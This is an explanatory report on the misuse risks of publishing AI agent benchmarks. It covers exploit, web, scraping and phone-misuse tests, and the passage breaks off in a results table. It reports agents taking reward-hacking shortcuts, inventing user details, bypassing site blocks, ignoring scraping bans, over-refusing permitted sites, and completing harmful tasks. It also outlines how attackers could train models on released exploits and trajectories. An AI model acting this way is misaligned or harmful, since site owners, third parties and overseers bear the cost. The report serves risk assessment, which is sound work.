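# Misuse risks in publishing agent benchmarks: spam, scraping and exploit generation

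## What an agent benchmark contains and what dual use means

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure agents, together with an environment for the tasks and a scoring method. Universities, AI companies and government institutes publish these benchmarks so that others can repeat measurements and compare models. Some of the tasks require skills that spammers, intruders and scrapers (people who collect website data in bulk by machine) also want. Some of the published files could also help them directly.

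### A web task and a security task

Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*, assembled 200 tasks for agents to carry out on live websites. They composed 90 from browsing histories that consenting participants had labelled, wrote 30 themselves, and had a language model draft the other 80 for people to check. In one task, the user wants a shortlist of exactly ten knee surgeons in New York. The agent starts at Google, opens each surgeon's official profile page, and keeps only those whose page mentions certain operations. It enters their names, affiliations, specialties and links in a spreadsheet, and leaves the ten pages open in tabs for the user to look at. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did this in 93 steps. A second language model scores the run by using the screenshots and actions to judge separately whether the agent met each of the task's six requirements.

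In the security example that follows, a vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone break a system's security rules. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines the term slightly more widely, to include bad configuration and design decisions as well as faulty code. A triggering input shows that the vulnerability exists without using it to do harm, typically by making the program crash. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Some definitions of an exploit are looser. CERT/CC's covers any software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which arguably includes software that only causes a crash.

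*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) defines an exploit as running an attacker's code with privileges it should never have had. Turning an input that triggers a bug into an exploit can take a lot of work. In one case, the input was five lines long and produced a harmless error message on the ordinary build of the software. GPT-5.4 used it to run its own code, though only with several standard defences switched off.

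That journey is what the benchmark tests. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities in everyday programs, in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a triggering input, a short description of the flaw, and a running copy of the vulnerable program. By default the researchers withhold the patch, which would point to the root cause. Somewhere the agent has no legitimate way to read, the environment stores a freshly generated secret called a flag, and an agent that submits the right flag has proved that it broke in. (The best agent in May 2026 managed 157 of the 898 within two hours per task.)

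### The parts of a release

A benchmark release can contain any of the following, and need not contain them all.

| Part | What it is | What researchers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions | The instructions, with any starting files | Giving every agent the same problem |
| Environment | What the agent acts on: live websites, copies of websites, programs, simulated tools | Letting actions have consequences that a scorer can inspect |
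| Harness | Software that connects a model to its tools and runs it on the tasks | Running many attempts under the same conditions |
| Verifier | The program or model that decides whether the agent completed a task | Scoring without a person reading every run |
| Reference solutions | Known correct answers, such as a finished script or a working exploit | Showing that a task is solvable and that the verifier accepts a right answer |
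| Trajectories | Recorded sequences of an agent's actions and observations | Auditing scores, studying failures, training new agents |
| Trained models and classifiers | Agents trained on the tasks, or models that label trajectories as, say, successful or unsafe | Baselines for comparison, and cheaper scoring |

Terminal-Bench, for example, is a widely used test of command-line work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each of the benchmark's 89 tasks as a folder containing an instruction, an environment, a set of tests and a worked solution. Anyone who downloads the folder therefore gets the answer along with the problem.

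Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes two kinds of harness. The evaluation harness supplies the tasks and records and grades the results, while the agent harness lets the model act. A score therefore measures the model and the agent harness together. Anyone who copies a well-made agent harness gets some of the measured ability with it, whatever model they plug in.

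Verifiers range from plain software tests to language models acting as judges, and their quality varies. Jang and colleagues compared theirs with human graders on 120 trajectories, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge that checked requirements one by one reached 0.85 at the level of whole tasks, while a judge that gave a single verdict on the entire trajectory reached 0.51.

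In ExploitGym, counting captured flags alone overstated success, because agents often broke in through a different flaw from the one they had been given. A second check, by a judge agent that reads the trajectory, cut GPT-5.5's count from 210 captured flags to 120 successes. That correction is right for a controlled measurement, but all 210 would be useful to an intruder, and Wang and colleagues treat the extra break-ins as a sign of capability.

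Good measurement and caution conflict most over reference solutions. Anthropic recommends one for every task, because a task that no agent ever passes is more often broken than hard. But for a security task, the reference solution is a working exploit. ExploitGym does not have one for every task, mostly because exploits are difficult to write. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation but also see an advantage, because complete answers are less likely to leak into future models' training data.

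Trajectories are logs that can also be used to train agents. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark built from recordings of people's real command-line sessions, describes in its related-work section a growing body of research that trains stronger agents on synthetic environments and agent trajectories.

### Dual use

A capability is dual use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Building software exploits is the standard example. Wang and colleagues point out that a defender who can build an exploit learns how severe a flaw is, which patches to install first and whether a protective measure works. The same ability lowers the expertise that an attacker needs.

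Web skills are dual-use in a less dramatic way. The knee-surgeon task is harmless, but its steps (find certain people, open each one's page, copy the details into a table) can also be used to harvest personal information. Jang and colleagues list automated scraping of personal information, more sophisticated phishing and bypassing websites' access controls among the possible misuses of agents like the ones they test.

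The term "dual use" does not always cover both legitimate and harmful uses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its own model, defines "dual-use capabilities" only as the model's ability to enable harm. The fuller sense is more useful for judging a publication because it includes the legitimate uses, without which the decision to withhold a file would be easy.

### Ability and compliance

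Odysseys and ExploitGym measure an agent's ability to do a task, while other benchmarks measure compliance, meaning whether an agent will carry out a user's harmful request. The best known of these, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024), has 110 handwritten, openly malicious tasks in 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. It expands them to 440 by varying how much detail and help the prompt gives. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport by email, but the tools are imitations, so no email is sent.

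The harm score measures how much of the malicious task the agent completed, so a higher score is worse. It relies mostly on fixed checks, such as whether the agent wrote to the right address. A language model separately judges whether the agent refused. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of requests and had a harm score of 13.5%, while Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% and had a harm score of 82.2%. Both models are long out of date.

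A high score is bad news because it shows that an agent is willing to attempt harmful tasks, but it is little evidence that the agent could carry out a serious crime. Andriushchenko and colleagues stress that the tasks are fairly easy and, because the tools are simulated, only stand in for real harm.

Each harmful task also has a harmless version. For the passport forger task, it is an email to a consulate about a lost passport. The harmless tasks give a baseline for the agent's competence. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) notes, in a survey of such tests, that pairing the tasks also prevents an agent from looking safe by refusing everything.

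*SEAM* (2026), a November test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, shows why that baseline matters. Each task has a harmful variant and a benign twin. GPT-6.1-sol at high reasoning effort took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but this does not look like judgement, because it did not finish 94.7% of the harmful runs or 74.7% of the benign ones. Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort does appear to have used judgement, since it never took the harmful action, stopped and named the risk in 90.3% of harmful runs, and completed 78.4% of the benign ones.

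How openly a request states its purpose also matters. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that commercial agents showed some awareness of overtly malicious tasks but largely missed those whose harm lay behind an ordinary-looking action. Dual use therefore also makes it harder for agents to recognize misuse.

Developers report the two kinds of measurement separately. xAI lists a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm under malicious use, and a success rate of 0.53 on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems, under dual-use capability. The capability tests ran without the model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues also ran their main experiments with safety filters off, under company programmes for approved security researchers, because a blocked request doesn't show what a model can do.

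Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that existing security benchmarks mainly measure ability and neglect the question of when an agent should refuse. This imbalance matters for misuse because a team that works to improve its compliance results is trying to make its agent less useful to criminals, while better ability results mean a more capable agent for whoever uses it.

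### Three separate concerns

Concerns about agent benchmarks can differ. One is that an agent will harm third parties during the test, for example by buying something, posting something or attacking a machine outside the experiment. Researchers address this through test design. Wang and colleagues cut their agents off from the internet except for a short list of sites needed to install software, Jang and colleagues kept to browsing and other low-impact actions on live sites, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used imitation tools and left out real people's names. These precautions protect bystanders during the experiment but don't affect how the benchmark files are used afterwards.

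The rest of this report is mainly about the other two concerns, which begin with publication. The first is misuse of the published files themselves. Someone might take a working exploit from the reference solutions, or run a released harness against a website whose owner never agreed to it. The benchmark's authors have considerable control over this risk, at least until release, because they choose which parts to publish, in what form and to whom.

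Misuse of the general skill is harder to assess. Benchmarks exist partly to make agents better. Anthropic says a test that agents mostly fail gives a team "a hill to climb", and Jang and colleagues suggest that the partial credit in their scoring could serve as a reward signal for training weaker models. If this works, the next generation of agents will be better at browsing or exploiting vulnerabilities for everyone, including people with bad intentions. It is very difficult to establish how much any one benchmark contributes to that improvement, since developers have plenty of commercial reasons to build better agents anyway.

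The two concerns overlap when a release can also be used to train models. An environment with an automatic verifier is both a set of files that someone can copy and a means of producing the skill. An attacker with enough computing power could in principle use it to train an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without a provider's controls. More often, the attacker would rent or download a model that someone else has improved using the benchmark, and may never have heard of the benchmark itself.

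## How a published benchmark could help an attacker

The important quantity is added capability, meaning what an attacker can do with the release that they could not do as easily without it, whether they use the published files or a model that the benchmark helped to improve. This is often less than it first appears, because much of the material was already public. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing collections of runnable vulnerabilities come from public disclosures and bug-bounty reports.

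### Copying solutions and scripts

The simplest thing to take is a reference solution, which saves the attacker the work of writing an exploit or a web script.

The attacker still needs a target on which the solution works. An exploit usually depends on one flaw in certain versions of one program, so the attacker has to find a system that still runs one of those versions and adapt the exploit to it. Adapting it can be hard, and Wang and colleagues note that a change of version or settings in the Linux kernel can require a different exploitation strategy. The exploit fails if the target has installed the patch, although many organisations are slow to do so. The published solution also gives the attacker nothing new if the same exploit is already online.

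Solutions to capture-the-flag challenges, the puzzles of hacking contests, are even less useful as files, because the vulnerable program usually exists only for the contest. But they can help a language model. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,361 public write-ups by contest players and matched some of them to 150 of their 658 challenges. They removed the flags and gave the write-ups to six models as hints. The average number of solved challenges rose from 168 to 217. The weakest model gained most in relative terms, from 12.9% to 21.1%. A solution written for experts can therefore help someone who couldn't follow it, as long as they have a model that can. However, the hints were for the same challenges the models had to solve, so the experiment is weak evidence about new targets.

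### Reusing the harness

A copied harness often includes instructions that someone has spent weeks improving. The attacker still has to supply the model, the computing budget and the target.

Good instructions seem mostly to save an agent time. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in which the agent reads a description and the source code and must produce an input that triggers the vulnerability. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, succeeded in 46.5% of 15-minute attempts when given a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities, compared with 43.3% of one-hour attempts without it.

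An attacker can also use a benchmark to write such instructions automatically. *SelfOp* (2026) describes a method in which an agent attempts a batch of CyberGym tasks, a model revises the agent's written instructions based on the results, and the cycle repeats. The agent's own model does not change. The experiment used 224 tasks for this tuning and kept 80 for the final test, partly because one pass through all of CyberGym costs about $3,000 in model fees. That cost would deter a hobbyist, but hardly a criminal group with a steady income.

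Still, a security benchmark's harness may give attackers little extra help, since good general harnesses are already public. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) credits its agent's CyberGym result to the agent's general architecture rather than to security guidance. In the same comparison, GPT-5.5 with open internet access solved 83.5% of the tasks using OpenAI's ordinary coding harness with an added instruction on submitting answers.

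A harness doesn't get the attacker past a provider's safeguards either. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88.2% of ExploitGym attempts, and in the rest the model made no progress towards an exploit. These attempts used default prompts, and a determined attacker would try others. An attacker with a capable open-weight model wouldn't face a provider's safeguards.

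### Training a model on the environment

Training a model on an environment with an automatic verifier takes four basic steps:

1. A model attempts each task several times, and the harness records the trajectories.
2. The verifier checks every attempt, for example by comparing the submitted flag with the real one.
3. The trainer discards the failures and keeps a few successes per task, so that easy tasks do not dominate.
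4. The trainer fine-tunes a model on these successes. This adjusts its parameters to make similar actions more likely in similar situations.

Reinforcement learning replaces the last two steps. The model attempts the same task several times, and the verifier's result for each attempt becomes a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions in higher-reward attempts more likely and those in lower-reward attempts less likely, so failed attempts also help train the model.

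CTF-Dojo, an environment built by Zhuo and colleagues, is an example of using security challenges to fine-tune a model. Two open-weight models attempted its 658 challenges, with up to 40 turns per attempt, and produced 1,006 successful trajectories. The researchers kept at most two per challenge and dropped those that were too long, then used the remaining 486 to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen3, another open-weight model. The largest improved by an average of 9.9 percentage points across three other contest benchmarks. The researchers had removed challenges that overlapped with those benchmarks, so the model was not just repeating answers.

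*Mastermind* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that used CyberGym's eight-milestone scale as the reward. The scale runs from inspecting the code to reproducing the flaw. A detailed score is useful for training because a model that never completes the task can still learn which attempts came closer. The same detail helps researchers see where an agent fails, so it would be odd to call it a design mistake.

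Besides the environment, the attacker needs hardware, which can be modest, and a model whose parameters they can change. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gave an imagined attacker eight GPU-hours on H100s, a type of data-centre chip, but no outside help or stronger model. The attacker's options included making repeated attempts, automatically changing the prompt or harness, and training the agent on its own successes. Within that budget, an agent's performance on a set of high-school contest problems could improve by more than 40% relative to its starting level. At the other extreme, Yang and colleagues used 256 GPUs to train a model with 397 billion parameters.

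The model must also succeed occasionally for the training to work. The two models that attempted CTF-Dojo solved 274 of the 658 challenges between them, so the other 384 contributed nothing to the fine-tuning. A beginner therefore can't expect a weak model to learn from the hardest environment available.

Another difficulty is that the model learns whatever the verifier rewards. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) points out that public environments generally calculate the reward from the end state, such as the final code or database, and that agents trained this way can learn to take shortcuts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a general-purpose model, gives examples from coding, such as agents that had to repair an old version of a program but downloaded a newer one and copied the fix. Xiaomi used another agent to search its environments for such loopholes, and it took several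 rounds to find and fix them.

Some shortcuts would not matter to an attacker, such as breaking in through an unintended flaw. But if an agent has learned to find an answer that the benchmark's builders left exposed, that skill is worthless against a real system. Lbath and colleagues make the related point that the idealised settings of capture-the-flag tasks transfer poorly to real software.

TarantuBench is a clear example of this uncertainty. Its page in Inspect Evals, a public catalogue of AI tests, describes web applications with hidden flags, where an agent succeeds if it submits exactly the right one. The second version has ten thousand AI-generated applications, each with a deliberate vulnerability. Its developer intends it both to measure and to improve models' security skills, and believes that security tools usually do the most good when defenders and researchers can all use them.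 The developer wanted to fine-tune a model on the applications and test it on other benchmarks before publication, but could not afford to. The developer also warns that a model trained mainly on TarantuBench might learn only the benchmark's version of security. It is therefore unknown whether this release would make a good training set for anyone, including attackers.

### Training on published trajectories

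Published trajectories save the attacker the first three training steps, because someone else has already run the attempts and checked them. The attacker needs only an open-weight model and enough hardware to fine-tune it, and can do this without a working copy of the environment.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that training an agent doesn't require a real environment. It used 6,188 public contest write-ups and two language models. One model played the contestant, while the other, which could see the write-up, imitated the computer's responses and occasionally gave a hint. This produced 9,464 simulated trajectories for training. The following table compares the result with three experiments that used real environments. The contest scores are averages over the same three benchmarks.

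| Experiment | Training data | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | 486 verified trajectories | Qwen3-32B | Contest challenges | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | 9,464 simulated trajectories | Qwen3-32B | Contest challenges | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Lbath and colleagues | Verified trajectories on deliberately planted flaws | Gemma 4 31B | Repairing real flaws | 58.0% | 72.7% |
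| Yang and colleagues | Verified trajectories on real flaws, plus repair and question-answering data | Qwen 3.5 397B | Triggering real flaws (CyberGym) | 29.6% | 58.1% |

By using real environments, CTF-Dojo achieved nearly the same result as Cyber-Zero with about a twentieth of the trajectories. But an attacker who has the write-ups can do without real environments.

The CyberFactory result is the most worrying of the four. The test used real software, and the model had the same harness and time limit before and after training, so the training is the likely cause of the improvement. Yang and colleagues released the task instances and noted that the trained model carries risks and that its users should be verified. This kind of work does not require a large institution. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how an independent team of seven trained three open-weight models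 on 164,269 verified trajectories. The models improved by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, and the best reached a success rate of 63.24%.

According to *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a model that imitates a stronger one may adopt its style without matching its ability, and may fail in situations the stronger model never demonstrated. The paper proposes adding a second stage of reinforcement learning with a verified reward, which again requires an environment. The results from Lbath and colleagues suggest that the success of imitation depends heavily on the starting model. Their largest model reached 72.7%, close to the 74.0% of the stronger model it learned from, while their smallest went from 6.0% to 10.7% at best.

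The trajectories may also be poor examples. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) criticises CTF-Dojo for accepting trajectories because they end with the right flag, without examining how the agent found it. Some successes may come from luck or from a quirk of the environment, and a model that imitates them learns to rely on that quirk.

### Waiting for better general models

An attacker who does none of this can still benefit by waiting for AI companies to use the benchmark. A developer that sees a low score can collect similar tasks, train its next model on them and release that model to everyone, including attackers.

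Xiaomi's report describes this process in unusual detail. Security tasks made up 4% of the reinforcement-learning mixture for MiMo-V2.6. Like CyberGym's tasks, they required the agent to trigger a described bug. The bugs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. Xiaomi considered CyberGym's verifier too unreliable to use as a reward, so it wrote its own. Between the previous Pro model and the new one, the CyberGym score rose from 40.0 to 94.0, and the ExploitGym score from 0.2 to 17.8.

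Not all of this can be attributed to the security tasks, let alone to the benchmarks, because the whole model changed between versions. *MiMo-V2.6* reports large gains in coding and office work too. The smaller Flash model scored 95.1 on CyberGym, slightly more than Pro, but only 6.0 on ExploitGym, so training a model to trigger bugs evidently doesn't make it equally able to exploit them.

The attacker also has no control over the result. The developer may add filters, restrict the strongest model to approved users or ban the attacker's account. Even so, benchmarks probably help attackers most by improving general models, because those improvements reach people who could never train a model themselves.

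### Testing for added capability

Whether a release is harmful on balance depends on more than whether an attacker could use it. A simple test multiplies three quantities:

**added harm = number of attackers × change in successes per attacker caused by the release × harm per success**

The result then has to be compared with the harm that the release helps defenders to prevent.

In an invented example, 200 attackers use a release, which raises their average number of successful attacks from 1.0 to 1.1 a year, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The added harm is 200 × 0.1 × $50,000, or $1 million a year. Publication would be justified if it helped defenders prevent more than $1 million in harm a year. If an equally good exploit is already online, the release adds no successful attacks and therefore no harm.

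An estimate of harm has to count successes per attacker over a period of time, not per attempt. A harness that lets someone attack twice as many targets at the same success rate doubles the harm, but a calculation based only on the success rate would miss this. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate attempts separately in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their models of nine kinds of cyberattack combine the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk, and no single factor explained the increase across the models.

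Murray and colleagues use a baseline attacker who makes little or no use of AI. A decision about publication should instead use an attacker who already has today's models, other public benchmarks and everything else on the internet. The change in risk is then much smaller and harder to estimate. Even with the simpler baseline, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The cybersecurity experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage than about probabilities.

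Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, suggest a less numerical approach based on three questions: whether a system could serve a malicious purpose at all, how well it would do so compared with other methods, and whether people actually use it that way. The training experiments above mostly concern the second question. They answer it only partly, because they show that models improve on tests but do not compare an attacker who has the release with one who has only the alternatives.

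Defenders' gains are no easier to estimate. The model that Lbath and colleagues trained became better at repairing flaws, and it also improved in programming languages absent from its training data, though only from 12.2% to 14.8% on a harder test. But a repair doesn't help until someone installs it, and defenders have to protect all of their software, while an attacker needs only one way in. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge in their CTF-Dojo paper that their method also lowers the technical barrier for attackers, but argue that open research with safeguards will still strengthen defence. They may well be right, but nobody has yet measured attackers' and defenders' gains in the same units.

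### What repeated attempts yield

A change in benchmark scores can differ from the change in attackers' success because the scores usually describe a single attempt at each task, while an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In May 2026 the best model on ExploitGym, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of 898 tasks, or 17.5%. If it had that chance of solving each task on every attempt, two attempts would solve about 287 tasks (1 − 0.825², or 31.9%), and ten would solve about 767. But when Wang and colleagues combined the results of all seven models, including extra runs of up to six hours per task, the total was only 239 solved tasks.

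The formula overestimates because tasks differ in difficulty. If the model had an even chance on 314 of the tasks and no chance on the other 584, one attempt at each would still solve 157 on average. Two attempts at each would solve about 236, and no number of attempts could solve more than 314. Some real tasks may also be impossible, since Wang and colleagues do not know whether every flaw in the benchmark is exploitable.

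The overlap between models supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks, 91 of which Mythos Preview also solved. If the two models' successes had been unrelated, they would have shared about 21, so it was mostly the same tasks that were easy for both.

This does not directly measure the effect of repetition, because the 239 comes from different models and time limits, and Wang and colleagues did not systematically repeat attempts with one model. Wei and colleagues did, allowing up to ten attempts per task on contest problems. Success rates rose significantly, but each extra attempt added less than the one before.

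Repetition also costs money. With standard defences switched off, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per ExploitGym task, so its 120 successes cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 each. And the attacker needs a target that allows repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that can be reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts, such as a website that locks an account after several failed logins. Against the second kind, the attacker may get only one try.

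A better model can achieve more than repeated attempts can. Xiaomi's comparison gives OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 30.3 on ExploitGym. If the tasks and settings were the same as in the May tests, it solved about 272 tasks, more than all the models tested then combined.

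## Web tasks and their use for spam and scraping

Spam and scraping are harder to recognise as attacks than exploits are, because they consist mostly of things people do on websites every day. Posting one review or copying ten addresses into a spreadsheet does no harm. The same steps become abuse when the review is false, the site forbids the copying, or a machine repeats them thousands of times.

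### Steps that ordinary tasks share with abuse

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) gave agents 153 everyday form-filling tasks on 144 live web platforms, including ordering food, applying for jobs, creating listings and rating products. Each agent received an invented person's profile, with an address, date of birth and CV, and a working email address for opening accounts and receiving verification codes. Its instructions authorised it to write reviews, send emails and create accounts in the user's name without asking for confirmation.

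Someone who posts fake reviews or registers fake accounts needs much the same things: an invented person, a mailbox, and an agent that can cope with an unfamiliar form. Some of the agents' mistakes would also be useful to a spammer, such as inventing details, which is a serious fault in an assistant for an honest user. In one ClawBench task, the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 worked through about forty screens to request car insurance quotes. When the site rejected the user's Toronto postcode, the agent entered one from New York and carried on. In another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a charity a phone number that it had made up. The judge passed both runs.

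Scraping similarly overlaps with research tasks. Besides the list of knee surgeons, Odysseys has a task that involves finding at least three trailers for under $10,000 on Craigslist, and another that compares ten recipes. Some agents also worked around obstacles without being told to. In 23 runs, GPT-5.4 read product data from a page's source code because the page had not displayed properly. When sites refused to serve a page, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes looked for a copy in a web archive. Jang and colleagues mention both behaviours in their discussion of misuse. An archived copy would help a user who wants a class timetable, but a site owner who had blocked access on purpose might object.

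Ordinary web tasks overlap just as closely with fraud. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* reports that almost every agent tested had its highest success rate on online fraud, because many of those tasks consisted of ordinary steps such as sending a message or posting contact details. The study also covers actions that are harmless once but harmful in bulk, such as liking posts or reporting another user. An agent that checks only its next action cannot detect this misuse.

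### What abuse needs besides the task

A spammer or scraper usually needs three things that a benchmark doesn't supply: accounts, network addresses and volume. A site can suspend an account that posts the same advertisement fifty times, and opening more accounts may require more mailboxes and phone numbers. Sites can also slow down or block an address that requests too many pages. Running agents at high volume is expensive.

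In Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes and $2.50 to carry out 100 steps, slightly more steps than GPT-5.4 needed to list the ten surgeons. If Opus collected ten profiles in every 100 steps, 100,000 profiles would take 5,000 hours of agent time and cost $25,000. An ordinary scraping program would be far cheaper because it doesn't call a language model before every click. Browser agents are more likely to help where such programs fail, for example when every site has a different layout or every message has to suit its recipient. An agent that can write code could also write the scraping program, in which case its programming skill would matter more than its ability to browse.

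Using agents to fill out forms is also expensive. The most successful agent in ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks at an average cost of $7.51 per attempt, or about $22.50 per success. GLM-5, an open-weight model, completed 24.2% at $0.64 per attempt, or about $2.60 per success. These costs would be too high for most comment spam, but perhaps not for a fraudulent application worth hundreds of dollars. Both models now have stronger successors, so the success rates are probably out of date.

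Websites' defences stopped many of the ClawBench agents. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that anti-bot checks contributed to eight of them and trouble logging in or signing up to five. The agents also behaved in ways that identified them as bots. They left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and did not move the mouse.

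The researchers treat this as a weakness to fix, and argue that agents need more human-like ways of interacting with websites. Their scoring rules fail an agent that cannot solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from machines), although the benchmark's terms say that its files are not for bypassing anti-bot systems. An honest user's assistant needs to get through these checks, but they are also one of the main obstacles to fake accounts, and a developer who trains an agent to score well on ClawBench has a reason to train it to pass them. This incentive probably contributes more to misuse than the task files, which mostly describe things anyone already knows how to do on a website.

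Some users of browser agents worry about spam, scams, ticket scalping and agents that get past CAPTCHAs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded these worries, among others, in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, which draws on 221 Reddit posts and interviews with 14 users. Such worries are poor evidence of how often any of this happens.

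### Whether agents follow websites' scraping rules

A site can state its rules on scraping in its terms of service, which are a contract with anyone who uses the site, and in robots.txt, a short file listing the pages automated visitors should stay away from. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *SCRAPEBENCH*, tested whether agents respect these rules. They started with the 3,000 most visited sites in a ranking based on Chrome data and removed adult sites, sites mainly in other languages, sites they could not reach from the United States, and sites that allow scraping only under certain conditions. Of the remaining 1,895 sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping and 269 did not.

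The researchers define "prohibited" broadly. A site qualified if its terms banned copying or redistributing its content, even if they never mentioned scraping, or if its robots.txt blocked a named AI company's crawler. The published sample lists the English Wiktionary as prohibited, although a free licence lets anyone copy its text. GPT-5.2 labelled the terms of service, and the researchers agreed with 97.9% of its labels in a sample they checked by hand. This is good evidence that the model applied the definition consistently, but the definition is still debatable.

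Six agents received an instruction to scrape each site's landing page, in eight versions:

1. The neutral version contained only the instruction.
2. The second added that most websites have rules about scraping.
3. The third told the agent to comply with the site's rules.
4. The fourth gave links to the rules.
5. The fifth included their full text.
6. The sixth combined the full text with an instruction to comply.
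7. The seventh added a strong legal warning that failure to comply could be a breach of contract or violate US anti-hacking law.
8. The last told the agent to ignore the rules.

An agent complied if it fetched no ordinary page from a site that prohibited scraping. The table gives compliance rates for four of the eight versions and for the human participants.

| | Neutral | Links to the rules | Strong legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
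|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | not tested |

When the prompt said to "ignore the terms", Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that banned scraping, but it also refused 98.5% of the sites that had no ban. It seems to have reacted to those words without considering the site. A scraper could avoid these refusals by leaving the words out, and Claude would then ignore almost every site's ban.

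When the prompt contained the rules, Claude could tell which sites prohibited scraping. In the fifth version, it refused 83.6% of the sites that prohibited it and only 8.2% of the others. Gemini did about as well, with 75.2% and 1.5%. But few users will paste a site's terms into every request, and someone who wants to scrape has no reason to. Imperial and colleagues suggest that AI companies might have to build similar rules into their own instructions to the model.

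Agents often looked up the rules and broke them anyway. When given links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt for every site and the terms for 82.8% of them, yet complied in only 14.2% of cases. Imperial and colleagues examined 535 runs in which an agent broke the rules and gave a reason. In almost 70% of these, the agent had found nothing against scraping in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. This mistake matters because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites prohibit scraping only in their terms. In another 18.5%, the agent misread the terms as permitting scraping.

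The human comparison involved 180 people in six groups of 30. Each person looked at 15 sites and decided whether to press a button marked "scrape", which displayed a saved copy of the page without contacting the site. With the neutral instruction, people complied with scraping bans far more often than any agent did. But they also declined to scrape 38.9% of the sites that had no ban, so much of their compliance was general caution. They received $9 whatever they chose, so caution didn't reduce their pay. The legal warning raised compliance to 65.1%, and people then declined to scrape 45.8% of the sites without a ban.

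ScrapeBench involves very little scraping. Agents could make at most five fetches per site, and each fetch returned no more than 8,000 characters. Reading one landing page puts hardly more load on a site than an ordinary visit, and far less than copying a million product listings would. Imperial and colleagues also do not call any particular run illegal, because the force of these rules depends on the country and the purpose of the scraping. ScrapeBench is therefore weak evidence about harm to websites, but better evidence that these models would mostly comply if a person simply asked them to scrape.

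The researchers also considered misuse of their data. Someone could use the site-by-site labels to train an agent to ignore the bans, or to avoid detection on the sites that have them. The added capability seems small, because a scraper can already read the rules on the sites themselves.

### Misuse tasks on real phones

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, published in June 2026, comes closer to actual abuse. It turns violations collected from official Chinese sources into instructions for 27 popular apps, including Weibo, WeChat and Taobao. The tasks include harassment, fraud, fake reviews and mass reporting. Because the paper's definition of misuse follows Chinese regulations, it also covers some things that many countries permit, such as posts that argue against marriage or flaunt wealth.

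Five agents attempted 50 of these tasks on a physical phone. The instructions were in plain language, without tricks to get around the models' safeguards. For comparison, the researchers did the same 50 tasks by hand, taking an average of 78 seconds per task.

| Agent | Completed, of 50 | Refused, of 50 | Time per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone (open-weight) | 48 | 0 | 88.8 s | negligible |
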